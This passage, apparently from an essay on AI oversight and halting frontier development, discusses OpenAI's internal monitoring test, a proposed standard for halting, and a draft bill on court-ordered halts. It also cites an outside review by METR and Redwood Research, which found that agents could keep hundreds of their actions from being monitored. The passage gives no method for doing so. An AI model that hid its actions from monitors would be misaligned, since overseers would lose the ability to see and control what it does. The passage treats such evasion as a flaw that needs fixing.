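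OpenAI itself judged that the test had been passed, though, and its standard was not demanding. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Outside checks would have been useful. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

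A halt should require much stronger evidence, because it has no natural end. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. A promise to stop needs a list of results that would trigger a halt, preferably held by someone outside the company.

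A court would probably want even more evidence. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been pitching in Congress. It would have let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. A confirmed jump on a hacking test couldn't meet that standard without evidence of how the model would cause the damage and why the safeguards wouldn't prevent it. Testers could look for that evidence during a five-day hold, and if they found it, the case for a halt would no longer depend on the jump being unexpected.
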